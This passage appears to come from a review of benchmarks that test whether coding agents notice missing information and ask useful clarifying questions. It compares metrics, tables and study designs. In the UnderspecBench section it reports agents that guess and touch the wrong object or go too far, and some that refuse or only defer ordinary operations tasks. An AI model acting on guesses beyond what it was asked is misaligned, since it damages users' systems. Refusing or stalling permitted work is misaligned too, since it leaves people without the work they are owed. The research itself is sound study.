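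The larger comparisons come from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulated users the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) ran a similar comparison with a single agent, GPT-4o. According to the summary in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. If the same is true of coding tasks, subtracting a fixed amount from the interaction resolve rate would not correct for a simulated user who is too easy to work with.

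## Measuring whether the agent notices missing information

An agent can recognise that a request is incomplete without mentioning it, so researchers cannot directly observe whether it has noticed. *Ambig-SWE* infers this from whether the agent asks the user a question, and takes silence to mean that the agent judged the issue complete.

### A test in which asking is optional

Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave the agent either the complete or the shortened version of each issue, chosen at random, and let it question the user while it worked. An ideal agent would ask about every shortened issue and none of the complete ones. The researchers counted only questions in the agent's first three turns, where a turn is one step of its work, such as running a command or sending a message. They set this limit because, they say, models rarely recover if they fail to engage early.

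Models almost never ask questions unless prompted to, so the researchers wrote three prompts that encourage questions with increasing force. The neutral prompt tells the agent to ask short, targeted questions if anything is unclear and to proceed if everything is clear. The moderate prompt tells it to check for missing details before attempting a solution, and to skip questions only when it is absolutely sure it has everything. The strong prompt adds that success depends on having all the relevant details, that even minor ambiguities can affect the outcome, and that the agent should skip questions only if it is 100% certain.

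The scoring can penalize an agent for following the strong prompt. SWE-bench Verified includes issues that OpenAI's reviewers graded 1 because some details were missing, but these issues are labeled "complete" in the test. If an agent asks about a missing detail, as the strong prompt requires, the test counts the question as an error.

### Two kinds of error

The false alarm rate, F, is the share of complete issues on which the agent asks anyway. The miss rate, M, is the share of shortened issues on which it doesn't ask. Accuracy is the share of all issues on which it makes the right choice. If half of N issues are complete and half are shortened, the agent makes F × N/2 errors on the complete ones and M × N/2 on the shortened ones. Dividing the total by N and subtracting it from 1 gives:

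accuracy = 1 − (F + M)/2

An agent that never asks (F = 0, M = 1) and one that always asks (F = 1, M = 0) both score 0.50. An agent that asks about a random 30% of issues also scores 0.50, because it raises false alarms on 30% of the complete issues and misses 70% of the shortened ones.

The six models in the experiment date from 2024 and 2025. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the false alarm rate and miss rate in brackets.

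| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.74 (8%, 44%) | 0.74 (10%, 42%) | 0.89 (3%, 18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.60 (0%, 81%) | 0.84 (24%, 9%) | 0.76 (36%, 10%) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.54 (0%, 97%) | 0.57 (2%, 90%) | 0.63 (6%, 66%) |
| Deepseek-v2 | 0.69 (30%, 31%) | 0.57 (8%, 83%) | 0.51 (4%, 94%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 (46%, 57%) | 0.47 (95%, 9%) | 0.52 (93%, 6%) |
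| Qwen 3 Coder | 0.50 (0%, 100%) | 0.50 (0%, 100%) | 0.50 (0%, 100%) |

A few reported accuracies differ slightly from the formula's results. For Haiku under the neutral prompt, the formula gives 0.515 but the reported accuracy is 0.54, probably because the random draw produced slightly more complete issues than shortened ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 0.89 with the strong prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.5 peaked at 0.84 with the moderate prompt and Deepseek's model at 0.69 with the neutral one, so a wording that raises one model's score can lower another's. The two Sonnet models are not strictly comparable, because Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder ran in a later version of the OpenHands scaffold with updated prompts.

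These scores also depend on the even split between complete and incomplete issues. If a share s of the issues is incomplete, the formula becomes accuracy = 1 − (1 − s)F − sM. If only one issue in ten were incomplete, an agent that never asks would score 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt would score about 0.96, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the moderate prompt would score only 0.78, because it would raise many false alarms on the complete issues. Accuracy also treats both errors as equally bad, although a needless question may take the user a minute to answer and a wrong patch may take an afternoon to deal with.

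### Willingness to ask and ability to discriminate

A model can do badly on this test because it rarely asks about anything, or because it can't tell complete issues from shortened ones. The two error rates let us distinguish these faults. The model asks on a share F of the complete issues and a share 1 − M of the shortened ones. The average of the two shares measures how readily it asks, and the second share minus the first measures how well it tells the two kinds of issue apart. When half the issues are complete, accuracy is 0.5 plus half that difference, so a prompt that raises both shares equally doesn't change the model's accuracy.

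In the next table, each cell gives the average share of issues on which the model asked, followed by the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32%, 48 points | 34%, 48 points | 43%, 79 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10%, 19 points | 58%, 67 points | 63%, 54 points |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2%, 3 points | 6%, 8 points | 20%, 28 points |
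| Deepseek-v2 | 50%, 39 points | 13%, 9 points | 5%, 2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45%, −3 points | 93%, −4 points | 94%, 1 point |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0%, 0 points | 0%, 0 points | 0%, 0 points |

Llama is the clearest case of a model that asks readily but doesn't distinguish underspecified issues from complete ones. The moderate prompt doubled how often it asked, but the difference between its asking rates on the two kinds of issue stayed around zero. Under the strong prompt, it failed to ask about only 6% of the underspecified issues, but it also asked about 93% of the complete ones.

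Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked too rarely under the neutral prompt. It asked about only 19% of the shortened issues but never about a complete one, so it could evidently tell some of them apart. With the moderate prompt, it no longer asked too rarely. The strong prompt went too far, since the additional questions were all about complete issues.

The strong prompt improved Claude Sonnet 4's discrimination much more than its willingness to ask. With that prompt, the model asked about 82% of the shortened issues instead of 58%, while its false alarms fell from 10% to 3%. If the prompt had only made the model more willing to ask, false alarms should have risen. Perhaps the wording led the model to examine each issue more carefully before deciding, but the experiment doesn't show why discrimination improved.

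The test reveals little about a model that seldom asks questions. Under the neutral prompt, Haiku asked questions on about 3% of the shortened issues, so its rate for shortened issues could not have exceeded its rate for full issues by more than about three points, however well it understood them. Under the strong prompt it asked more often, and about 85% of its questions were on shortened issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that as models ask more, they become equally likely to ask about either kind of issue, particularly the smaller models. Llama fits that conclusion, but Haiku does not. Deepseek's model asked less often with each stronger prompt and also became worse at distinguishing the two kinds of issue, which the researchers call counterintuitive.

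Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, so its results don't show whether it can distinguish incomplete tasks from complete ones. The researchers attribute this to a rigid routine for solving SWE-bench issues, and it asked productive questions once they forced it to. Newer models also need prompting to ask questions. King and Flanigan found that GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two open models rarely sought information from the user in the ordinary OpenHands scaffold, even though every task was incomplete and the agent had a tool for messaging the user.

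### What an agent's silence means

An agent can notice a gap and fill it without asking, as Qwen did when fixing the issue about two-digit years. In its written reasoning, Qwen tried to work out what the issue meant and looked for code comments that might reveal the intended behaviour, so it had clearly recognised an open question. It had nobody to ask in the hidden condition, but the same behaviour in the optional test would count as a miss.

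Researchers could check whether an agent notices missing information by having it state what it thinks is missing before it starts work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar outside software, with simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them underspecified. Its prompt has the model estimate its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in the next action. Averaged over five models on the household tasks, this raised a combined score for asking when necessary by 36% over one earlier method and 73% over another.

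*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at agents that stop without acting. Its benchmark, UnderspecBench, covers operations work such as deleting old branches of a project, restarting a service or rolling back a release. It has 69 tasks with 32 wordings each, or 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. Within each task, the environment and the correct action stay the same. The agent can run commands without approval.

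A program checks what the agent changed. If it finds no action, a language model reads the agent's last message and classifies the run as an answerable question, an outright refusal or a deferral, meaning the agent only analysed the problem, wrote a plan or did a dry run. The remaining runs without action presumably ended with empty output, the paper's other category. A human annotator agreed with 85 of 100 of the language model's labels.

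| Scaffold and model | Acted | Asked | Refused | Deferred | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% | 1.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 11.1% |

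Ambig-SWE's scoring would treat everything outside the "Asked" column as silence, even though an agent that stops after a dry run may well have noticed that the instruction was incomplete, and has at least done no damage. Codex-5.1-mini is the clearest example of why not asking doesn't have to mean not noticing. It asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it deferred and acted more often. The model is the same in both, so it probably recognises gaps about equally well, and the scaffold affects whether it then asks. Ji and colleagues suspect that asking is more prominent in Codex because the scaffold offers a tool for it, although they didn't test this.

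How often agents asked also depended on what was unclear. They asked steadily more often as the target became vaguer, for example when the instruction mentioned only "the old one" and several objects fitted. The effect of vague intentions was less regular. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs when the intended action was clearest, 63.1% at the third of four levels, and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent missing a target can easily ask which of the visible candidates is meant, while a vague intention gives it nothing definite to ask about. The potential damage made little difference. The same agent asked in 42.0% of low-risk runs and 47.1% of high-risk runs.

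Many of the agents that went ahead were guessing. When they acted on a precisely named target, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Agents touched the wrong object or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent. The abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but the correct range for all runs is 27% to 46%.

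### Questions that come later

Some agents counted as silent may ask after the third turn. Ambig-SWE allowed most models 30 steps per issue and gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder up to 100, so three turns are 10% of the allowance for the older models and 3% for the newer ones. Ambig-SWE also reports that, when required to ask questions, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. A three-turn limit penalises this considerate behaviour, so some of Sonnet 4's misses may be questions that came too late to count, although a longer limit would also pick up more false alarms.

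*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured when newer models ask questions unprompted. Three models each ran 100 sessions on underspecified office tasks in a simulated company, with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions, and Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. Across the models, 72% of first questions came between a quarter and half of the way through. If coding agents behave similarly, a three-turn limit would miss most of their questions on a long task.

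The paper classes GPT-5.2 as an "over-clarifier", but its design can't support that label. Every task had something missing, so a question might have been warranted in every session, and the model asked in only 52% of them. Showing that it asks too much would require testing it on complete tasks.

To test whether a late question is still worth asking, Gulati and colleagues turned off the asking tool and inserted the missing detail themselves, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed for the complete task. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use with short tasks, agents told their goal at the 10% point had a success rate of 0.78. The rate was 0.50 at 30% and 0.39 at 70%, about the same as the 0.40 for agents that never learned the goal.

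For software repair, the study ran three models on 18 variants of tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Context | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

In every row here, even an answer at the 90% point is better than never getting one, contrary to the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. A coding agent can usually rewrite its patch when it learns something new, whereas an agent that has already called the wrong tools may be unable to undo the effects. The samples are small, with 12 to 31 combinations of task and model per cell, and the context row is too erratic to interpret. The results are still a reason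 to record late questions in coding experiments.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

A model can pick out Ambig-SWE's shortened issues by their length alone. Including short but complete issues, such as the sympy report of the `kernS` crash, would control for this. Without that control, Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.89 probably overstates how well it would notice missing information in real requests.

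Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hide the gaps much better. Their benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 that require a database query in SQL. Human annotators put three to five gaps, which the paper calls blockers, into each task. Of these blockers, 42% are missing values, such as what a parser should return when it fails, 36% are ambiguous instructions, and 22% are contradictions. The annotators aimed for gaps that an agent would discover only as it worked and could not fill by guessing or searching. They kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model came close to 90% with all the answers.

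Trinh and colleagues checked that the gaps were hidden by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks without access to the database or its documentation. The model could still ask questions, but it found only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore both. An agent that uses only the text of the request to decide whether to ask would miss most of the gaps.

The agent asks through a tool in which a language model compares each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Recall is the share of gaps the agent resolves, and precision is the share of its questions that target one. The main score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

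Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is low if either one is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

The results for the software tasks are below. The solve rates allow each model three attempts.

| Model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
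|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

None of these early 2026 models resolved even 40% of the gaps, although all are much stronger than any model in Ambig-SWE. The sharp drop in solve rates is less informative than it looks, because an agent must resolve every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 35% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in only 1.5% of attempts. Recall is a better measure of noticing, though it also depends on how the agent words its questions. An agent that senses a problem but asks too broadly gets the reply "irrelevant question" and no credit.

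Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on the SQL tasks than on the software tasks, with a recall of 61.2% and a precision of 54.3% on SQL, while the GPT models did slightly worse on SQL. A single score for how well a model notices gaps would hide these differences between tasks. Trinh and colleagues also describe different ways agents failed, drawing on more than 3,600 failed runs. Some agents confidently held a false belief and showed no sign of noticing a gap, while others detected plenty of uncertainty and made the error anyway. Ambig-SWE's test cannot distinguish between these two groups.

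### How often agents ask in real sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. King and Flanigan cite it for the finding that agents sought clarification 1–2% of the time. That figure comes from an early release, which contained 6,000 sessions according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). The current release has almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, and in it Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sought clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. Users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

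Many turns need no question, since developers often ask the agent to explain code or commit a change. Nobody has labelled which requests were incomplete, so the miss rate can't be calculated from the 3% figure. Sessions average about 13 prompts, so the share of sessions with a question may be much higher than 3%. The count seems to rely on Claude Code's dedicated question tool, in which case it omits questions the agent writes in ordinary replies. The developers are early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes it.

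Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API. According to a summary reposted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues note that they found a much lower share of agent stops than Anthropic did. The two studies had different users and may count questions differently.

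Researchers could use the SWE-chat labels to estimate a real miss rate. The labels mark corrections, in which the user supplies missing information or redirects the agent. Researchers could sample these corrections and judge, from what the agent knew at the time, which ones a question would have prevented.

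## Measuring the quality of the agent's questions

An agent can ask questions and still get no new information, as Llama 3.1 70B did when it asked about workarounds. Researchers therefore score the questions separately from the decision to ask. They compare the questions with a list prepared in advance, check whether the user could have answered them, have a language model rate the answers, or measure how much the answers change the information the agent has.

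### Information gain

*Ambig-SWE* measures information gain with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The researchers used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into 1,536 numbers. They embedded the shortened issue and then the agent's "cumulative knowledge" after the conversation, which presumably means the shortened issue plus the user's answers. Information gain is the cosine distance between the two:

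information gain = 1 − (P · Q) / (‖P‖ × ‖Q‖)

Q is the embedding before the conversation and P is the embedding after it. P · Q is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. ‖P‖ is the length of P, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The distance is 0 when both embeddings point the same way and grows with the angle between them.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the shortened issue's embedding were (4, 3), which has length 5. If the user correctly names the faulty method and the embedding moves to (3, 4), also of length 5, the dot product of the two embeddings is 12 + 12 = 24, so the gain is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If the user only repeats the complaint and the embedding becomes (8, 6), which points in the same direction as (4, 3), the gain is 0. If the user invents a requirement and the embedding moves the other way, to (5, 0), the gain is 1 − 20/25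 = 0.20, five times the gain from the correct answer.

The researchers also tried measuring the agent's distance to the complete issue, which should distinguish the correct answer from the invented one. If the complete issue were (0, 5), the correct answer would cut the distance from 0.40 to 0.20, and the invented one would raise it to 1.00. In practice, the measure hardly differed between models. The researchers explain that a complete issue contains formatting, links and conversational remarks that the agent doesn't need. An agent that learns one decisive method name can therefore remain far from the complete issue, while an agent that collects irrelevant details gets closer.

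They therefore kept the original measure, which does separate the models, though not necessarily by the quality of their questions. A long answer may move the embedding further than a short one, whether or not it helps. The researchers also acknowledge that the measure weights all information equally.

Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest gain at 0.101. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 0.135, Claude Sonnet 3.5 0.136, Claude Sonnet 4 0.171 and Qwen 3 Coder 0.179. Llama also asked the fewest questions, 2.61 per issue, compared with 4.03 for Sonnet 4 and 6.02 for Qwen.

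Dividing the gain by the number of questions favours any model that stops early, because later answers often overlap with earlier ones. On this measure, Sonnet 4 scores well ahead of Qwen, with 0.042 per question compared with 0.030. But Llama scores 0.039, level with Haiku and better than Sonnet 3.5, although its questions were the vaguest.

As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the user's answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and new they were. Llama averaged 3.58, and the more capable models all scored around 4. The ratings confirm that Llama learned less but barely distinguish the other models. GPT-4o was also rating its own answers, since it had played the user.

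### Exploring the code before asking

The number of questions an agent asks depends partly on when it asks them. The Claude Sonnet models explored the project first, while Deepseek's model and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, and some of their questions were about details they could have found in the code.

On the issue about a method that fails on byte input, both Sonnet models asked almost the same two questions: which method failed and on what input. The user could name the method but had no specific example of the input. Haiku tended to ask three questions from a fixed template, whatever the issue. Deepseek's model often asked for more detail about the implementation than the user could supply.

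The table shows the share of issues on which the user told the agent which file to change. This gives some idea of how often agents asked for things they could have looked up.

| Model | Questions per issue | Issues on which the user named a file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.80 | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.03 | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.02 | 18.6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.49 | 24.7% |
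| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.61 | 30.3% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 4.57 | 30.7% |

The two models that explored first got file paths from the user least often, as one would expect if they had already found the files. This measure is imperfect because the simulated user sometimes named a file when the agent had asked about something else.

*Ambig-SWE* credits exploration for Sonnet 4's efficiency and says the model matched Qwen's information gain with 50% fewer questions. By the paper's own counts, Sonnet 4 asked 33% fewer, which means Qwen asked roughly 50% more. The comparison also isn't a fair test of the two strategies, because the experiment forced Qwen to ask questions before doing anything else. The standard instructions also told agents to question the user first and explore afterwards, so Deepseek's model was just following instructions. A fair test would run the same model twice, once asking first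 and once exploring first.

Exploring the code before asking questions still makes sense for a coding agent. Reading a file requires nothing from the user, and an agent that has seen the code can ask about a particular function instead of the problem in general.

### Whether the user could have answered

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) judge the questions themselves, so a talkative simulated user can't improve the score. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano each wrote questions for 500 shortened issues, before a separate coding agent started work. GPT-5 then compared every question with both versions of the issue and gave it one of three labels:

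- **Answerable:** the complete issue contains the answer and the shortened one does not.
- **Redundant:** the shortened issue already contains the answer.
- **Unanswerable:** neither version contains the answer. Generic requests such as "provide more details" also count as unanswerable.

In a later comparison on 250 of the issues, GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per issue, of which 37% were answerable. GPT-5 nano asked 5.2, of which 34% were answerable. Each model therefore averaged fewer than two questions per issue that asked about a missing detail the user had.

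Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the coding agent's success levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share of answerable questions fell. They suggest that useless questions and their answers clutter the material the agent works from. Another possible reason is that models ask more questions about harder issues, which would hold down the success rate even if the extra questions were useful. The study didn't vary the number of questions on the same issue, so it can't separate these explanations.

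The researchers also looked for traits that distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and grouped what they found into four pieces of advice.

| Advice | Answerable example | Unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can share | The stack trace | The order in which middleware runs |
| Ask for exact values | The Python version | The optimal version |
| Ask for the smallest useful piece | A ten-line script that shows the bug | A description of the whole architecture |
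| Ask for something the user can do or see | The output of a test command | What would happen after a refactoring |

This is sensible advice, but the statistics behind it are weaker than they look. The paper reports 60 distinguishing characteristics and describes all of them as statistically significant, but nine have no mark of significance in the appendix. Many are also near-duplicates, because they come from three lists of 20, one of which pools the questions that the other two analyse separately. The differences are also modest. On the paper's scale, where 0 means no difference, the median for each piece of advice lies between 0.07 and 0.11. The strongest trait, a request for evidence the user can copy and paste, reaches 0.19.

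The labels reflect only what the issue's author wrote down, and a user could find out more. On an issue about matplotlib, a plotting library, GPT-5 nano asked whether the bug also appeared with other backends, the components that draw the plot. The complete issue doesn't say, so the question counts as unanswerable, but a real user could probably have switched backends and checked. A question can also count as answerable without being useful. An agent that asks for the Python version on every issue will often get an answer, but it will often make no difference to the fix.

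### Matching questions against a list

An experimenter who has listed the missing details can count how many of them the agent asks about. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 419 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems from online platforms. Each problem is a self-contained exercise in which the model writes a short program from a written description, with no repository to explore or existing code to break.

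Two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each problem and wrote a key question and answer for each deletion. The model could ask one question per turn, for up to six rounds. GPT-4o decided whether each question matched a key question, taking the majority of three judgments. Its decisions agreed closely with human ones on a sample (Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). If the question matched, the model received the stored answer; otherwise, it received a reply that nothing was unclear on that point.

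Precision, recall and F1 work here as they do in *HIL-BENCH*, with key questions in place of gaps and no credit for asking the same one twice. None of these scores depends on the order of the questions, so Fang and colleagues add the turn-discounted key question rate, or TKQR. A key question earns 1/log₂(turn + 1) points, which is 1 point on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. The rate is:

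TKQR = points earned / points for asking only key questions from the start, over the same number of turns

The maximum in the denominator stops growing once the key questions run out.

On a problem with two gaps, a model that asks a key question, then a useless one, then the other key question earns 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. The maximum is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so its TKQR is 0.92. Another model asks one key question and starts programming. Because it used only one turn, it earns 1 point out of a possible 1. Its TKQR is 1.00 even though it never learned about the other gap, so TKQR needs to be read alongside recall.

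*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a similar benchmark of self-contained problems, avoids this fault in one of its scores. That score uses the same discount but divides by the total number of missing details, so a model that finds one of two and stops gets 0.50. ClarEval's simpler measure of speed, the average turn on which a model obtained each detail, has a similar fault to TKQR because it ignores the details the model never obtained. CodeLlama-70B did better on this measure than Claude Opus 4.1, averaging 1.60 turns to Opus's 1.90, even though it recovered 39% of the missing details and Opus recovered 93%. Counting turns also favours models that pack several questions into one message, which saves the user waiting time but gives them more to read and answer at once.

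The six models in the original *ClarifyCodeBench* experiment, mostly from 2025, did poorly. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best TKQR, at 0.30. The problems had 1.65 gaps on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 questions per problem. Letting it reason at length before answering left its TKQR at 0.12. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22 questions per problem, more than enough to cover the gaps, but its TKQR was only 0.29 because many of its questions weren't about the gaps. When a problem had two gaps, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time.

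Some of these misses may not be real failures. In one published example, the problem describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes one card. The annotators deleted a sentence saying that the stack is never empty when a card has to be removed, but a careful reader can infer this from the remaining numbers. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, which contradicts the text it still had. In another, the annotators removed a sample answer about finding the shortest palindrome, but the remaining text still asks for the shortest one. A model that understood either problem would have had no reason to ask, and not asking would have lowered its recall.

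### Asking only when the answer changes the program

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), later work by the same group, tests more directly whether a question is worth asking. A model proposes many questions about a problem, each with two plausible answers, and the method discards questions that are irrelevant or that the text already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and all six run on the same set of at least seven inputs. The question is kept only if, on some input, at least two of the three programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ. The agent then picks from the remaining questions, taking earlier answers into account, and can ask up to five.

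For small decisions in a short program, checking whether both answers to a question lead to the same behaviour works well as a filter. If they do, the agent doesn't need to ask the user. The table averages the results over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Precision also counts questions about 80 complete problems, where every question is unnecessary.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | TKQR |
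|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt that allows questions | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% | 20.6% |
| Ask-or-Assume, in which a second agent reviews the decision to ask | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| ClarifyGPT, which asks when sampled programs disagree | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% | 26.0% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% | 38.3% |

An agent can get a low F1 by missing key questions or by asking many off-target ones, and the averages don't distinguish the two. With the simple prompt, 59% of GPT-5.5's questions were on target, but it asked only 15% of the key questions. With ClarifyGPT, GPT-5-mini asked 37% of the key questions, but only 14% of its questions were on target. Programs sampled from the same description can behave differently because one of them has a bug, and ClarifyGPT then asks about something that was never unclear. CONTRA is less prone to this because it compares groups of programs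 that make different assumptions.

Fang and colleagues also ran one model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two ordinary coding scaffolds. Its F1 was 9.6% in Claude Code and 10.6% in OpenHands, compared with 19.9% with CONTRA. OpenHands asked about 26 of the 80 complete problems, while Claude Code and CONTRA asked about four each.

The better questions improved the programs only slightly. GPT-5.5's F1 rose from 24.1% with the simple prompt to 42.4% with CONTRA, but the share of incomplete problems it solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share solved rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. This may be partly because models guess many of the deleted details correctly. CONTRA also still misses most of the key questions, and one wrong guess can make a program fail.

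Applying these scores to repository issues would require a reliable list of what each issue leaves out. The lists that Zhou and colleagues reconstructed from accepted changes are one candidate.

### Which missing details matter most

A list gives every gap equal weight. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried to rank the six categories of information they had removed from issues. They used Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

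They ran a coding agent on 700 shortened issues with nobody to ask and recorded whether it solved each one. For each issue, they also recorded whether each of the six categories had been hidden. They then trained three standard statistical models to predict success from these yes-or-no entries, and used Shapley values to divide each prediction among the categories.

To illustrate the division with two categories and invented numbers, suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of success with neither category, 40% with error information alone, 30% with implementation details alone, and 44% with both. Adding error information first raises the prediction by 20 points. Adding it after implementation details raises it by 14, from 30% to 44%. The Shapley value of error information is the average of these increases, 17 points. For implementation details, the two increases are 10 and 4, which average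 7. The two values add up to the full rise of 24 points. With six categories, the calculation averages over 720 possible orders.

The researchers averaged the absolute values over the issues and the three models. Error information had the highest average at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098, expected behaviour at 0.057 and external references at 0.036. One explanation they offer is that an error message or stack trace often points to the code that needs fixing.

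The confidence intervals overlap, so the order could easily change with another sample, and the researchers call it an indicative trend. The scores are also not percentage points of success. They show the size of an effect but not its direction, so a category could rank high by making success less likely.

The evidence that the statistical models predict well also has a problem. The paper reports that each model was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. But the agent solved only 23.7% of the shortened issues, so always guessing "failure" should be right 76% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the six entries improved the models' predictions only a little, so a ranking based on the models deserves less confidence. A more direct test of the ranking would hide one category at a time from the same issue and run the agent several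 times on each version.

### Eleven questions about one issue

Issue sphinx-10435 in the benchmark, from the documentation tool Sphinx, illustrates both the labels and the ranking. The shortened version of the issue reports unexpected spaces around pieces of code in PDF output, but leaves out the details of the error, how to reproduce it and the software versions. The table shows three models' questions, abridged, with the judge's label for each. CLARITI is a small model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained to ask answerable questions about the categories they ranked highest.

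| Model | Question | Label | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Versions of four tools, and any custom settings | Answerable | Version |
| GPT-5 nano | A minimal snippet that shows the problem | Redundant | Reproduction |
| GPT-5 nano | The exact steps used to build the PDF | Answerable | Reproduction |
| GPT-5 nano | Whether other languages or HTML output are affected | Unanswerable | Reproduction |
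| GPT-5 | Versions, and the command that builds the PDF | Answerable | Version |
| GPT-5 | How the user set up the highlighting, with the configuration file | Answerable | Version |
| GPT-5 | A minimal project with its LaTeX file, and whether the spaces are explicit in it | Unanswerable | Reproduction |
| GPT-5 | When the problem began | Answerable | Version |
| CLARITI | Screenshots of correct and incorrect output | Answerable | Error |
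| CLARITI | An example that reproduces the problem | Answerable | Reproduction |
| CLARITI | Software versions | Answerable | Version |

CLARITI had the highest share of questions labeled answerable, with three of three, compared with three of four for GPT-5 and two of four for GPT-5 nano. It was also the only model to ask for error information, the top-ranked category.

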